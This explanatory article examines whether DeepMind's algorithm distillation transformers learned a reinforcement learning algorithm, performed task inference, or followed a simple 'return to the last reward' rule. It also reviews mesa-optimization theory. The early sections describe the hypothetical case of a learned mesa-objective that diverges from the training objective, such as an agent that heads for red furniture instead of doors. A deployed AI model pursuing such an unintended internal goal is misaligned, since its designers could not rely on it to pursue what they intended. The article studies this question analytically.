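# Algorithm distillation as evidence that sequence models learn optimizers

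## What is a learned optimizer, and why did algorithm distillation look like one?

Algorithm distillation is a method for training a neural network to imitate a learning process. Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They recorded reinforcement learning agents improving at many small tasks, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each recorded action from the events before it. When given a task that wasn't in its training data, the transformer improved over successive attempts, even though its weights stayed fixed.

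In the broad sense, a learned optimizer is a trained network whose computation improves a policy or a solution, by any method. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, had worried for some years about a narrower kind that searches for ways to achieve an objective represented inside the network. Some thought DeepMind had now produced one. That depends on what happens inside the transformer, and quite different mechanisms could produce the same rising scores.

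### A hidden square in a grid

Dark Room, one of the environments in the DeepMind experiments, is a nine-by-nine grid with one goal square. The agent (the program that acts) receives its own coordinates but not the goal's. At each step it moves one square left, right, up or down, or stays where it is. Every step on the goal square earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. An episode lasts 20 steps, after which the agent returns to the centre and the goal stays where it is. A task is one choice of goal square, so Dark Room has a family of 81 tasks.

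A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a|s). For example, "three squares up, two to the right, then stay" is a policy that works very well for one of the 81 tasks but is useless for most of the others. A policy's quality is its expected return. The return is the sum of rewards Σ γᵗrₜ, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. If the goal is in a corner, eight steps from the centre, a perfect policy collects reward for roughly the last dozen steps of each episode. An agent new to the task can't know that policy and has to search for the goal. It can visit at most 20 new squares in an episode, so searching the whole room takes at least four episodes, and wandering aimlessly will usually take more.

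A reinforcement learning algorithm is a procedure that uses such experience to improve a policy. It has to balance exploration, trying squares whose value it does not know, against exploitation, returning to squares that have already given a reward. It also has to assign credit to earlier actions. For example, if the reward comes on the eighth step, the seven steps before it should get some of the credit too. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually store the policy in the weights of a neural network and adjust those weights gradually by gradient descent as experience comes in.

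Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm more abstractly, as any policy that maps a long history of observations, actions and rewards to probabilities for the next action. The history must be long enough to span learning updates. This definition is convenient because it turns learning into a sequence that a network can imitate, but it is also very permissive. A crude rule of thumb that looks back over earlier episodes counts as an algorithm, just as a full reinforcement learning method does, so the name "algorithm distillation" doesn't show what the transformer has learned.

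### Changing the weights or reading the context

A transformer processes a sequence of items, such as words or, in this case, observations, actions and rewards. Its central operation is attention, in which a layer computes a query vector at each position and compares it with the key vector at every position it can attend to. The closer the match, the more that position's value vector contributes to the result. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where D is the dimension of the vectors and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. A causal transformer masks out everything later in the sequence, so each prediction depends only on the past.

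A network's context is the stretch of past steps it takes as input. In Dark Room, a transformer's context of 100 steps would cover five episodes, and a reward from six episodes ago could no longer affect its actions.

Such a network can therefore improve at a task in two ways. Gradient descent can change its weights during training, or its weights can stay fixed while its context fills with useful information, which lets the same computation give better output. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the second on a large scale with the language model GPT-3. They put worked examples of a task in its context, typically between 10 and 100, and had it continue the text. Its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several, without any change to its weights. They called this in-context learning,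 and in a footnote they deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training.

In-context reinforcement learning is in-context learning by trial and error. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang et al., 2025) uses the term for agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on context, such as their own history of actions and observations, without any parameter updates. The agent has to generate that context by acting, failures included, and then use it, without worked examples from a human. The ambiguity in the GPT-3 footnote also applies here.

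### What makes something an optimizer

The alignment side of the question depends on how *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's weights for those with low error. A planning program that compares routes and takes the shortest is one too.

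This definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, so watching a system succeed cannot by itself establish that it is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search, since its designer did the searching beforehand. They say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which training has optimized to make few errors but which generally do no optimizing themselves.

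When training produces a network that searches in this way, there are two optimizers. The training process is the base optimizer, and it selects networks according to the base objective. The network is the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"), and its own search uses the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective; it is whatever internal objective happened to perform well in training, and it can later favor different behavior from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent with the mesa-objective of reaching red things would do equally well in training, but in a building with blue doors and red furniture, it would navigate competently to the furniture.

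"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a system's behavioural objective as the goal it appears to pursue. More formally, this is the objective that would be recovered by a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed actions. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. An agent that walks straight to the hidden square has, roughly, the behavioural objective of reaching it, whether or not its network represents that goal.

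Why would training ever find a mesa-optimizer? For tic-tac-toe it has no need to, since a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pull towards internal search to grow with the variety of situations a network must handle, and they sketch a toy model of it. Suppose an environment has N variants, each requiring a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend, one bit being enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that applies x bits of its own to whichever variant it meets, and must spread the rest over all N variants. Each variant then benefits from

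(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N. With many variants, that is, it pays to build internal optimization even when each further bit of it is very expensive.

The paper presents this argument as a rough sketch with questionable assumptions, and the main assumption fails in Dark Room. There, the number of goals, N, is at most 81, and the routes to neighbouring goals share nearly all their steps. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a mesa-optimizer in a small grid.

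### Networks that learn in their activations

The idea that a network could contain a reinforcement learner was six years old when algorithm distillation appeared. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The network received its past actions and rewards along with the current observation. It faced one randomly drawn task for several episodes in a row, and its hidden state reset only when a new task began. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to maximise total reward over all of a task's episodes.

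The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network trained on its total reward over several episodes has to explore its task quickly, because what it finds early raises its reward later, so nobody needs to program exploration in.

The first test was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. With 5 machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 78.7 on average, against 49.9 for random play and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a classical strategy with an optimality guarantee. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate recorded Gittins play, and the gap closed. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. This experiment looks much like a small version of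 algorithm distillation, though the recordings came from a bandit strategy rather than a network in training.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) independently reached the same design in *Learning to reinforcement learn* and described it in stronger terms. They wrote that one reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights, and the network's dynamics come to implement a second, separate one. In their simplest experiment, a recurrent network with 48 hidden units was trained on 20,000 two-armed bandits and then tested on 300 new ones with its weights frozen. It lost less reward to bad choices than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance, so its improvement within a task came from the rewards it had just received.

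Wang and colleagues also emphasised that a learned procedure adapts to regularities in its training tasks. If two machines' payout probabilities always add to one, a pull on either gives information about both, and a network trained on such pairs can use this information, while UCB and Thompson sampling do not. They counted this adaptation as an advantage of learned algorithms. It also makes the algorithms harder to interpret, since a procedure that closely fits one family of tasks may be little more than knowledge of that family. Duan and colleagues wrote that their agent must act on its belief about which task it is in.

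Hubinger and colleagues considered these two papers the closest that existing machine learning research had come to producing mesa-optimizers, and they cited Duan and colleagues as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. However, they reported the inner learning procedure as the papers' claim rather than asserting it themselves. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether any given model was an optimizer, because the networks were opaque and "optimizer" had no precise general definition.

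The warning became relevant in August 2020, when a post on the forum LessWrong, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, presented this line of work to alignment readers. The discussion included most of the later argument over algorithm distillation. One reader took learning with frozen weights as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid, then grew less sure after the researcher Rohin Shah objected that the result followed from basic theory, since any good policy for a task with hidden features must depend on its history. Another commenter thought the result gave no information about the internal structure of models and hence little about mesa-optimization. A third suggested that a simple heuristic might be enough: choose the image that gave the most reward over the last ten steps, with an occasional random pick. The reply was that such networks do something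 richer, approximating Bayesian inference by tracking just enough statistics to act well under uncertainty about the task.

### Algorithm distillation and three readings of it

Algorithm distillation replaces the reward-driven training of these earlier networks with prediction. Laskin and colleagues ran a source algorithm on many tasks, saved each complete learning history, and trained a causal transformer to predict the next action from a context covering more than one episode. Since the recorded agent keeps improving, they argued, accurate prediction requires the transformer to infer both the agent's current policy and the slightly better policy that follows it. In October 2022, some alignment researchers saw this as a mesa-optimizer found in practice. The training objective included no reward, the architecture was that of a language model, and the trained model improved at unfamiliar tasks,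 at times faster than the source algorithm. Sam Marks recalls in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* that the work first seemed to him "strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer in the wild", but he changed his mind after looking more closely at the tasks. A commenter on his post had not been surprised by the result, reasoning that generative models can simulate agents tolerably well and that a model that simulates a learner will appear to learn.

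The evidence has to separate three readings, which Dark Room makes concrete.

The transformer may have learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its layers would then implement something like a general method, estimating how good various actions are and revising those estimates as rewards arrive. Such a network should be able to improve at tasks rather different in kind from those in its training data.

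The transformer may instead be doing task inference. In training, it has learned that there are 81 possible goals and how to reach each one. In a new room, it gives every square a probability of 1/81 and rules out squares as it crosses them without reward. After 20 empty squares, each of the remaining 61 has a probability of 1/61, and a single reward identifies the goal. On this account, the network improves by identifying which task it faces from the family it was trained on, so it could not improve in this way on a task outside that family.

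The least impressive possibility is that the model follows the simple rule Marks proposed, returning to where it last found reward and otherwise wandering. To follow this rule, the model only has to look back through the context for a reward. It doesn't have to estimate value or keep a list of possible tasks.

Once an agent in Dark Room has reached the goal, and while the reward is still in its context, all three mechanisms send it back to the goal square. Before that first reward they can differ, because an agent that reasons efficiently about goals heads for squares it hasn't visited, while one that wanders returns to squares it has. They can also differ if rewards are unreliable or if the new task involves something other than walking to a fixed place.

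## What did the algorithm distillation experiments do and find?

The recordings for algorithm distillation come from ordinary reinforcement learning. In Dark Room, the researchers pick a goal square at random and use the source algorithm to train a new agent until it reliably reaches that square. They repeat this with new agents for many other goals. Each recorded learning history therefore starts with near-random wandering and ends with direct walks to the goal.

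The next step is to train a causal transformer on these records. Full histories are too long for the context, because the cost of attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so Laskin and colleagues trained on random windows that span several episodes. At each step of a window, the transformer gives a probability to every possible action. Training then lowers the negative log-likelihood of the actions that the recorded agents really took:

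L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the action at step t of the history for task n, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the observation at that step, hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾ is the history before it, and P_θ is the probability from a transformer with weights θ. An action to which the transformer assigns a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 90% adds 0.11. Rewards are only inputs to the transformer, so the loss gives a recorded step away from the goal the same weight as a step towards it.

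Finally, the researchers freeze the weights and put the transformer in a test task with an empty context. The transformer was trained to predict another agent's next action, and it now chooses its own actions by sampling from its predicted probabilities. After each action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, which join the action in the context. Once the context is full, each new step replaces the oldest one.

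### Why predicting a learner could produce one

A network trained on recorded behaviour normally reproduces that behaviour, including the mistakes. Laskin and colleagues expected a network trained on learning histories to do more than this because of the order of events in them.

Suppose a window from Dark Room begins when the recorded agent reaches its goal in about three episodes out of ten. By the end of the window, the source algorithm has updated the agent several times, and the agent reaches the goal a little more often. A model that predicted the average of the agent's earlier behaviour would be slightly out of date, so its loss would be higher. To predict well, the model has to track the improvement, so Laskin and colleagues say that it must learn a "policy improvement operator", which takes one policy and gives a slightly better one. When the model later chooses actions itself, those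 slightly better actions enter the context, and its next predictions are based on them.

This argument is about what the model must output and leaves open how the model computes that output. The model might estimate where the goal is and how far the agent's training has got, then predict what a typical agent does at that stage. The argument also applies only if the improvement shows up within a single window. Many source algorithms change a policy only slightly from one episode to the next, so modelling the change may improve the model's predictions very little in a short window.

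Laskin and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why earlier transformer agents had not improved by trial and error. Gato, a DeepMind model that handles many tasks, learned from records of experts, which don't show the experts improving. Decision Transformers, which predict actions given a target score, learned from records of agents in training, but their contexts on Atari covered only 10 to 17 steps of games that can last for thousands.

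### Hidden goals in three grids and a maze

The researchers chose environments that offered many tasks, did not easily reveal the current task through the agent's observations, and had episodes short enough for several to fit in an ordinary transformer's context. Atari episodes are too long, and the games' screens or frequent rewards often reveal the task. These conditions make it easier to attribute any improvement to trial and error, but they also limited the main experiments to small worlds where the agent mostly has to find out where something is.

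The first environment was the nine-by-nine Dark Room, with 20-step episodes. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid, so there are 289 squares to search instead of 81. It also gives a reward of 1 only once per episode, when the agent reaches the goal, so nearly all the rewards in a history are zeros.

Dark Key-to-Door uses the same nine-by-nine grid. The agent starts each episode on a random square and has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each of which gives a one-time reward of 1. The key and the door can each be on any of the 81 squares, so there are 81² = 6,561 tasks.

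Watermaze is a three-dimensional environment based on a classic test of spatial memory in rats. The agent has 50 steps to find a hidden platform, and coloured patterns on the walls help it remember where the platform was. The agent receives images of 72 by 96 pixels and chooses among eight ways of moving and turning. The platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so there are infinitely many possible tasks.

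In the grid environments, the source algorithm was A3C, which trains a policy together with an estimate of how much reward each situation will lead to. It used 100 actors, which are copies of the agent that gather experience in parallel and share what they learn. In Watermaze, the source algorithm was a version of DQN, which estimates the value of each action, with 16 actors. The researchers collected 2,000 learning histories in the grids and 4,000 in Watermaze. Since Dark Room has only 81 goals, many of its histories must share a goal.

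The transformer was tiny compared with language models. It had four layers, four attention heads per layer and an embedding size of 64, so it represented each item in the sequence as 64 numbers. Its layers had a little over a million weights in total. During training, the researchers randomly masked 30% of the input items, or 50% in the hard Dark Room, to keep the network from memorising its data. In Dark Key-to-Door, in-context reinforcement learning appeared at every network size they tried, though deeper and wider networks did better. It also appeared in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, but with lower scores.

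### Rising scores with frozen weights

Laskin and colleagues trained five transformers per environment from different random starting points and ran each one on 20 test tasks, for 1,000 episodes in the grids and 160 in Watermaze. Average return rose over the episodes in all four environments. In Dark Key-to-Door, average return came close to the maximum even though the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks.

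The most informative comparison was with expert distillation, a model with the same architecture and multi-episode context but trained only on data from agents that had finished learning. Its scores stayed flat or fell in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. They rose slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, which Laskin and colleagues attributed to the random starting squares, since an agent that starts near the key can find it without searching. They attributed the failures to the lack of searching in the expert data. An expert in Dark Room walks straight to the goal, so its records contain no examples of what to do when the goal is unknown.

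The long context is therefore not enough to produce the improvement, and the data also matter. However, learning histories differ from expert records in two ways. They get better over time, and they contain a great deal of searching and failure. The comparison does not show whether the model needs both or only the second.

The researchers also compared the model with its reward-trained predecessor, RL². They trained RL² in the environments for a billion steps and treated its final performance as an approximate upper bound. Algorithm distillation matched it in the grids and came within 13% of it in Watermaze, without interacting with the environments during its own training. Training a model to predict from records can therefore produce roughly the same final performance as training it directly for reward.

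Laskin and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to explore, assign credit and generalise. They inferred exploration from its success in the hard Dark Room, where rewards are rare, and credit assignment from its high returns in the ordinary one, since its context contains the reward at each step but no episode totals. Both inferences rest on scores, and the researchers raised the scores in the hard room by using label smoothing, which trains the network to leave some probability on actions that the recorded agent did not take. Label smoothing also makes the model act a little more randomly, which may itself help it find a hidden square. Some of its exploration may therefore come from label smoothing instead of the source algorithm.

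### How much context the improvement needs

If the model improves by using earlier episodes, it should stop improving when its context is too short to hold them. To check this, Laskin and colleagues trained several versions with different context lengths. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. Signs of improvement first appeared with a context of about one episode, probably because such a context still holds most of the previous episode when a new one starts. The paper gives the test environment as Dark Room in the text but as Dark Key-to-Door in the caption to the learning curves. Four episodes are 80 steps in Dark Room and 200 in Dark Key-to-Door.

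This is good evidence that the improvement depends on information from earlier episodes, and that the model isn't just reproducing a fixed pattern of behaviour that improves with time. But the result is consistent with the model having learned a reinforcement learning algorithm, inferring the task, or following a rule for returning to past rewards, since all three need a record of what happened before.

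In another test, the researchers filled the context with stretches of behaviour from the source algorithm's histories on held-out Dark Room tasks, ranging from almost random to almost expert, and let each model continue from there. The expert-distillation model improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the behaviour it was given. The algorithm-distillation model improved on every starting policy until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the starting policy was better. It can therefore build on another agent's experience as well as its own. However, better policies also visit the goal more often and so leave more rewards in the context, and that information alone could explain the faster improvement.

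### Learning faster than the source

The trained model needed much less experience of a new task than its source algorithm did. This is partly because the source algorithm's 100 or 16 actors each improved with help from the experience of all the others, but the researchers saved each actor's record separately.

To see whether the transformer's speed depended on parallel actors, Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with a single actor on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each. They kept only every tenth episode, which shortened each history to 200 episodes, so performance improved more from one episode to the next. A transformer trained on the shortened histories again learned new tasks much faster than A3C.

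These comparisons count only the experience each method uses on the new task. A3C starts every task with an untrained network, while the transformer has already trained on thousands of histories from the same family of tasks. In the single-actor test, producing those histories took about four million episodes. The transformer does learn new tasks faster, which could be useful to someone who faces many similar ones. But this doesn't show that it has found a better general-purpose algorithm than A3C, because its earlier training on similar tasks could account for the speed.

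The source algorithms also reached slightly higher final performance. They used a separate network for each task, while the transformer used one set of weights for all the tasks in an environment.

### What the original experiments left out

Laskin and colleagues trained and tested each transformer within one environment, so they did not test transfer between task families, such as from Dark Room to Dark Key-to-Door or Watermaze. Successful transfer would have counted against task inference. Their only deliberate change between training and testing was in a bandit problem, where the better machines were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered in testing.

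"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" includes attention maps showing that the transformer attends to steps from several earlier episodes, but it does not disable or alter parts of the network to test which parts the transformer's improvement depends on. The experiments therefore show that the transformer's behaviour changes and establish some of the conditions for that change, but they do not identify the computation behind it.

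### Later reproductions and extensions

Other groups have since reproduced the basic effect with different source algorithms. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, used PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. They repeated the grid experiments and added Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. On five types of Meta-World task, algorithm distillation learned to handle new positions of objects and goals, with success rates between 67% and 96%. They also argued that the distilled model inherits its source's slowness and keeps repeating poor actions for a while after better ones appear in its context. They then trained the network to predict the results of actions as well, and added a planning program that uses it to compare possible futures. This raised success on peg insertion from 73%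 to 83% but made little difference on most of the other tasks.

*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) also reproduced the effect, and its bandit experiment supports the original finding about context. Ma and colleagues interrupted a series of 100 pulls halfway through with a run of meaningless steps. A model with a short context lost its earlier experience during the interruption and had to explore again. A model with a longer context handled an interruption of 50 steps, the length used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200. Adding a compressed memory of older steps to the transformer let it handle all three lengths.

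The effect can be hard to obtain. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) tried random training settings for Dark Room with 60 training goals and 1,000 histories. Finding the best model took more than 400 attempts with standard algorithm distillation, but about 20 with an added attention layer that detects repeated sequences in the context. In Dark Key-to-Door with only 100 training goals, the standard method never reached good performance within the training budget, while the modified one came close to optimal.

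The training records don't have to come from a learner. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, took finished expert policies and mixed random noise into their actions, starting with purely random actions and gradually reducing the noise to zero. The records look like learning histories, although no agent learned anything while producing them. A 300-million-parameter transformer trained on such records still improved over successive episodes, and it nearly matched the experts on its 87 training tasks, which ranged from robot locomotion to industrial control. A model can therefore improve in this way without having copied a reinforcement learning algorithm from its data.

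Genuine learning histories may still teach something that noise-made records do not. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on noise-made records failed to generalise outside its training distribution in a version of Dark Room with safety costs, and attributes this to the records not reflecting real learning. Genuine histories have also failed. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) describe earlier models that were trained on the histories of a safety-constrained learner and never achieved a positive return on two locomotion tasks. They replaced the learner with a designed teacher that searches until its first reward or cost and then hands over to an expert. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), calls the distribution of histories "the critical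 design variable".

Extending the effect to different kinds of task has been harder. The *Vintix* model worked under moderate changes to familiar tasks, such as 10% more or less gravity, but mostly not on new tasks. Its better results on new tasks were 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inwards, and on two others it did no better than random actions. Polubarov and colleagues noted that 87 training tasks are very few compared with the thousands in the grid experiments. In the follow-up *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to a decision-pretrained transformer, which learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of experience in a task. They trained it on 209 tasks and tested it on 46 others from the same ten domains. When given expert examples, it reached 78% to 102% of expert performance on the unseen tasks in four of the domains,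 and in most domains it did about as well without the examples. It still cannot work in an entirely new domain, because each format of observations and actions needs its own trained input and output layers.

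## Could a simple rule explain the improvement?

In every grid and maze that the DeepMind researchers used, the agent has to find one or two fixed places and go back to them. Sam Marks objected in 2022 that the tasks within an environment differ only in the goal's position, so they count as different tasks only in a very narrow sense. Since the goal doesn't move between episodes, the agent can learn everything it needs from a single rewarded episode. A transformer could therefore score well by returning to where the agent received a reward, if the context contains one, and otherwise moving around more or less at random. Marks strongly suspected that the trained transformers had learned roughly this rule, with a few corrections, instead of a general method of reinforcement learning.

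### How little there is to learn

Dark Room has 81 equally likely goals, so identifying the current one takes log₂(81), or about 6.3 bits of information, equivalent to six or seven yes-or-no questions. Identifying a key-and-door pair takes log₂(6,561), or about 12.7 bits. The source algorithm stores its solution to each task in tens of thousands of network weights and adjusts them over many episodes, but Dark Room tasks differ only in the goal's coordinates. The agent observes its own coordinates, so it can locate the goal as soon as it receives its first reward. How to walk to a given square is the same in every task, and the transformer can learn that during training.

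Following the rule also earns nearly the maximum score. The nine rows are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 steps from the centre row, an average of 20/9. The same is true of the columns, so the average walk from the centre to a goal is 40/9, or about 4.4 steps. An agent that walks straight to a known goal and stays there collects roughly 16 of a possible 20 rewards, and no policy can do better. Similarly, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, describe a demonstrator that averages 6.36 in the same room as performing at 40% of the optimum, which puts the optimum at about 15.9.

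The rule also produces a gradually rising average. Suppose that each episode of wandering has a 10% chance of crossing the goal, and that the agent returns to the goal in every later episode. Ignoring the few rewards it collects in the episode when it first finds the goal, the average return after n episodes is about

16 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This gives an average of 6.6 after five episodes, 10.4 after ten and 14.1 after twenty. Each run stays at zero until the agent happens to cross the goal, then jumps to about 16. The average rises smoothly because the jumps come at different times. Nothing in these runs resembles a gradient step, which would change the policy slightly in the direction of higher reward. In a real room, a wandering agent finds nearby goals much sooner than goals in the corners, so the average would rise steeply at first and then more slowly.

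Laskin and colleagues plotted averages over 100 runs per environment, so their curves can't show whether individual runs improved suddenly or gradually. Their finding that the transformer learned faster than its source algorithm also fits the rule, because a gradient-based learner needs many rewards to adjust its weights enough to change its behavior, while the rule needs only one.

### Why expert distillation fails

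The same network failed when trained on expert data, which contained no learning. This could suggest that algorithm distillation had taught the transformer a learning process, but Marks explained the failure differently. Every episode in the expert data ends with a reward, so the rewards carry almost no information, and the network cannot learn to behave differently after an episode without one. He guessed that the expert-distillation agent picks a goal position familiar from training and keeps walking there, whether or not it is rewarded.

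Marks agreed with the researchers that this agent fails to explore, but he thought the successful model's exploration was probably just imitation of an incompetent agent when it doesn't know what to do.

The test with ready-made contexts supports part of his account. The expert-distillation model stayed near the level of the behaviour it was given, as one would expect. Experts take much the same walk in episode after episode, so a network trained on them learns to continue whatever it sees. If its first walk in a new room goes to the wrong square, it predicts another walk to the same square, and nothing in the expert data teaches it when to stop copying. In learning histories, the recorded agents do not keep repeating their unrewarded walks, so a model has to take account of the rewards to predict which walks will recur.

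According to Marks, the expert data lacked unrewarded episodes. Records made with fading noise, the method later used for *Vintix*, contain them. Zisman and colleagues made such records in Dark Room and Key-to-Door using programs that already had the goal's location, so rewards did not affect the programs' actions. Transformers trained on fading-noise records still improved over successive episodes, in both grids and in Watermaze. But performance in the records also improves over time, so the experiment does not show that unrewarded episodes alone would be enough to produce this improvement.

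### Findings that need additions to the rule

The rule requires the last reward to remain in the context, and the context length needed for this depends on the environment. In Dark Room, an agent that has found the goal can stay on it until the episode ends, so its latest reward is one step old when the next episode begins. That reward must then stay in the context while the agent walks back to the goal, which takes at most eight steps, so a context of about ten steps, or half an episode, could be enough. In Key-to-Door, each reward comes once per episode, and an agent that reaches the key early must keep that reward in its context for about 50 steps, or one episode.

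The first signs of improvement appeared at a context of about one episode. This therefore fits the rule well if the test environment was Key-to-Door and less well if it was Dark Room. The rule can also explain why near-optimal performance required a longer context. A copying agent could benefit from the extra memory if it sometimes made mistakes. With only one episode in context, a single failure to reach the door would leave the agent with no record of the door's position, and it would have to search again.

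Key-to-Door also requires the agent to keep track of its progress, because it has to go to the place of the first reward, notice that it has the key, and then go to the place of the second. Each episode starts on a random square, so the agent can't repeat an earlier sequence of moves and has to work out a route from wherever it is. These requirements add modestly to the rule. The average distance between two random squares is about 5.9 steps, so the whole trip takes about 12 of the 50 steps available.

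The rule could also explain the transformer's success with unfamiliar key-and-door pairs. Across 2,000 learning histories, a typical square would hold the key about 25 times and the door about 25 times, and the rule can treat the two positions separately. Learning the rule does seem to require many examples, though. When Laskin and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, models trained on 18 or fewer showed no in-context improvement on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 showed some, and the best were trained on 1,212 and 2,424. This may be because a network trained on only a few goals can predict the records just as well by memorising the goals.

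Watermaze gives the agent images instead of coordinates, so the agent has to recognise places from the patterns on the walls and steer towards them. A commenter on Marks's post raised this environment as a harder case. Visual navigation is a more complex skill than walking on a grid, but it is the same skill for every platform position, and the transformer had 4,000 learning histories to learn it from. In a new task, it still needs to find only one location.

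The rule explains the model's response to poor demonstrations less well. If the context already contains a reward, an agent following the rule should perform near-optimally in the next episode, however poor the demonstrator was. The DeepMind model took longer after poor demonstrators, though contexts without any reward could explain part of the delay. Marks also allowed for a correction to the rule, in which the model acts less competently when its context looks like the early training of an incompetent agent. On that view, the model estimates how skilled the recorded agent has become and performs at a similar level.

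Two later results support this correction. In Key-to-Door, Ma and colleagues found that algorithm distillation scored lower than methods trained with optimal actions or target returns, which they attributed to the source algorithm's poor performance. A model that simply walked to known places wouldn't be held back by a poor source algorithm. Zisman and colleagues varied how quickly the noise faded in their records. The models improved most when the noise took 2,000 episodes to fade, and less when it took 200, 4,000 or 10,000. They suggested that a very slow fade makes the improvement too small to see within one context. A model that only looked up the last reward wouldn't need to see that improvement, so the models were probably also tracking changes in skill.

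However, the transformers did not reproduce the demonstrator's faults exactly. In Dark Room, the best demonstrator in one set of records averaged 6.36, and a transformer trained on that set reached 14.08. The demonstrator's errors were random, so its intended move was still the most common one, and a network that favoured the most likely move would take a straighter path. The transformer's score is close to what a network following that rule would score.

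A simple rule would need the largest addition to explain the bandit experiment. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of UCB, an algorithm that favours slot machines with a high average payout and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the transformer performed nearly as well as UCB, even on test problems where the machines that tended to pay best were different from those in training. A player who always returned to the last machine that paid out would keep going back to poor machines after lucky pulls. To come close to UCB when payouts are random, a model probably needs something like a running average for each machine.

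We can judge whether a rule with this many additions is still simple by what the model takes from its context. A model can track the key, recognise walls and imitate a certain level of skill while using the reward only to mark a place. Once it keeps estimates of how good several options are, revises them as rewards arrive and chooses by comparing them, it is running a learning algorithm, if only a small one. The bandit result suggests that models do this, but the navigation results can be explained without it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Transformers distilled from UCB and from Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, matched those algorithms' internal states and updates much better than random transformers did. That goes beyond copying, although random transformers are an easy comparison to beat.

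### Replies to Marks

One reader replied that the tasks were narrow because this was early work, and that narrow tests don't show that the method is limited to them. It might be possible to explain the results away, but the transformers might also have distilled some of the source algorithm. Marks answered that he would have expected these results from a description of the experiments, and that the tasks seemed to have been chosen so that a short context would be enough. He added that an agent in a large environment with random events can't work out the effects of its actions if its observations keep dropping out of the context.

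Both points can be right. If the rule is enough to solve a task, success at that task is weak evidence that the network has a general learning algorithm, but it isn't evidence that the network lacks one. The rule also remained a hypothesis, because Marks inferred it from the tasks and scores without examining a trained model.

The commenter who was not surprised argued that generative models can simulate agents that learn. Their view would not have changed much even if the paper had clearly shown a model learning a good reinforcement learning algorithm. This argument makes a learned algorithm more plausible before looking at the data, but it doesn't help decide whether these transformers have one, since the same ability would let a model imitate an agent that wanders at first and later walks straight to its goal.

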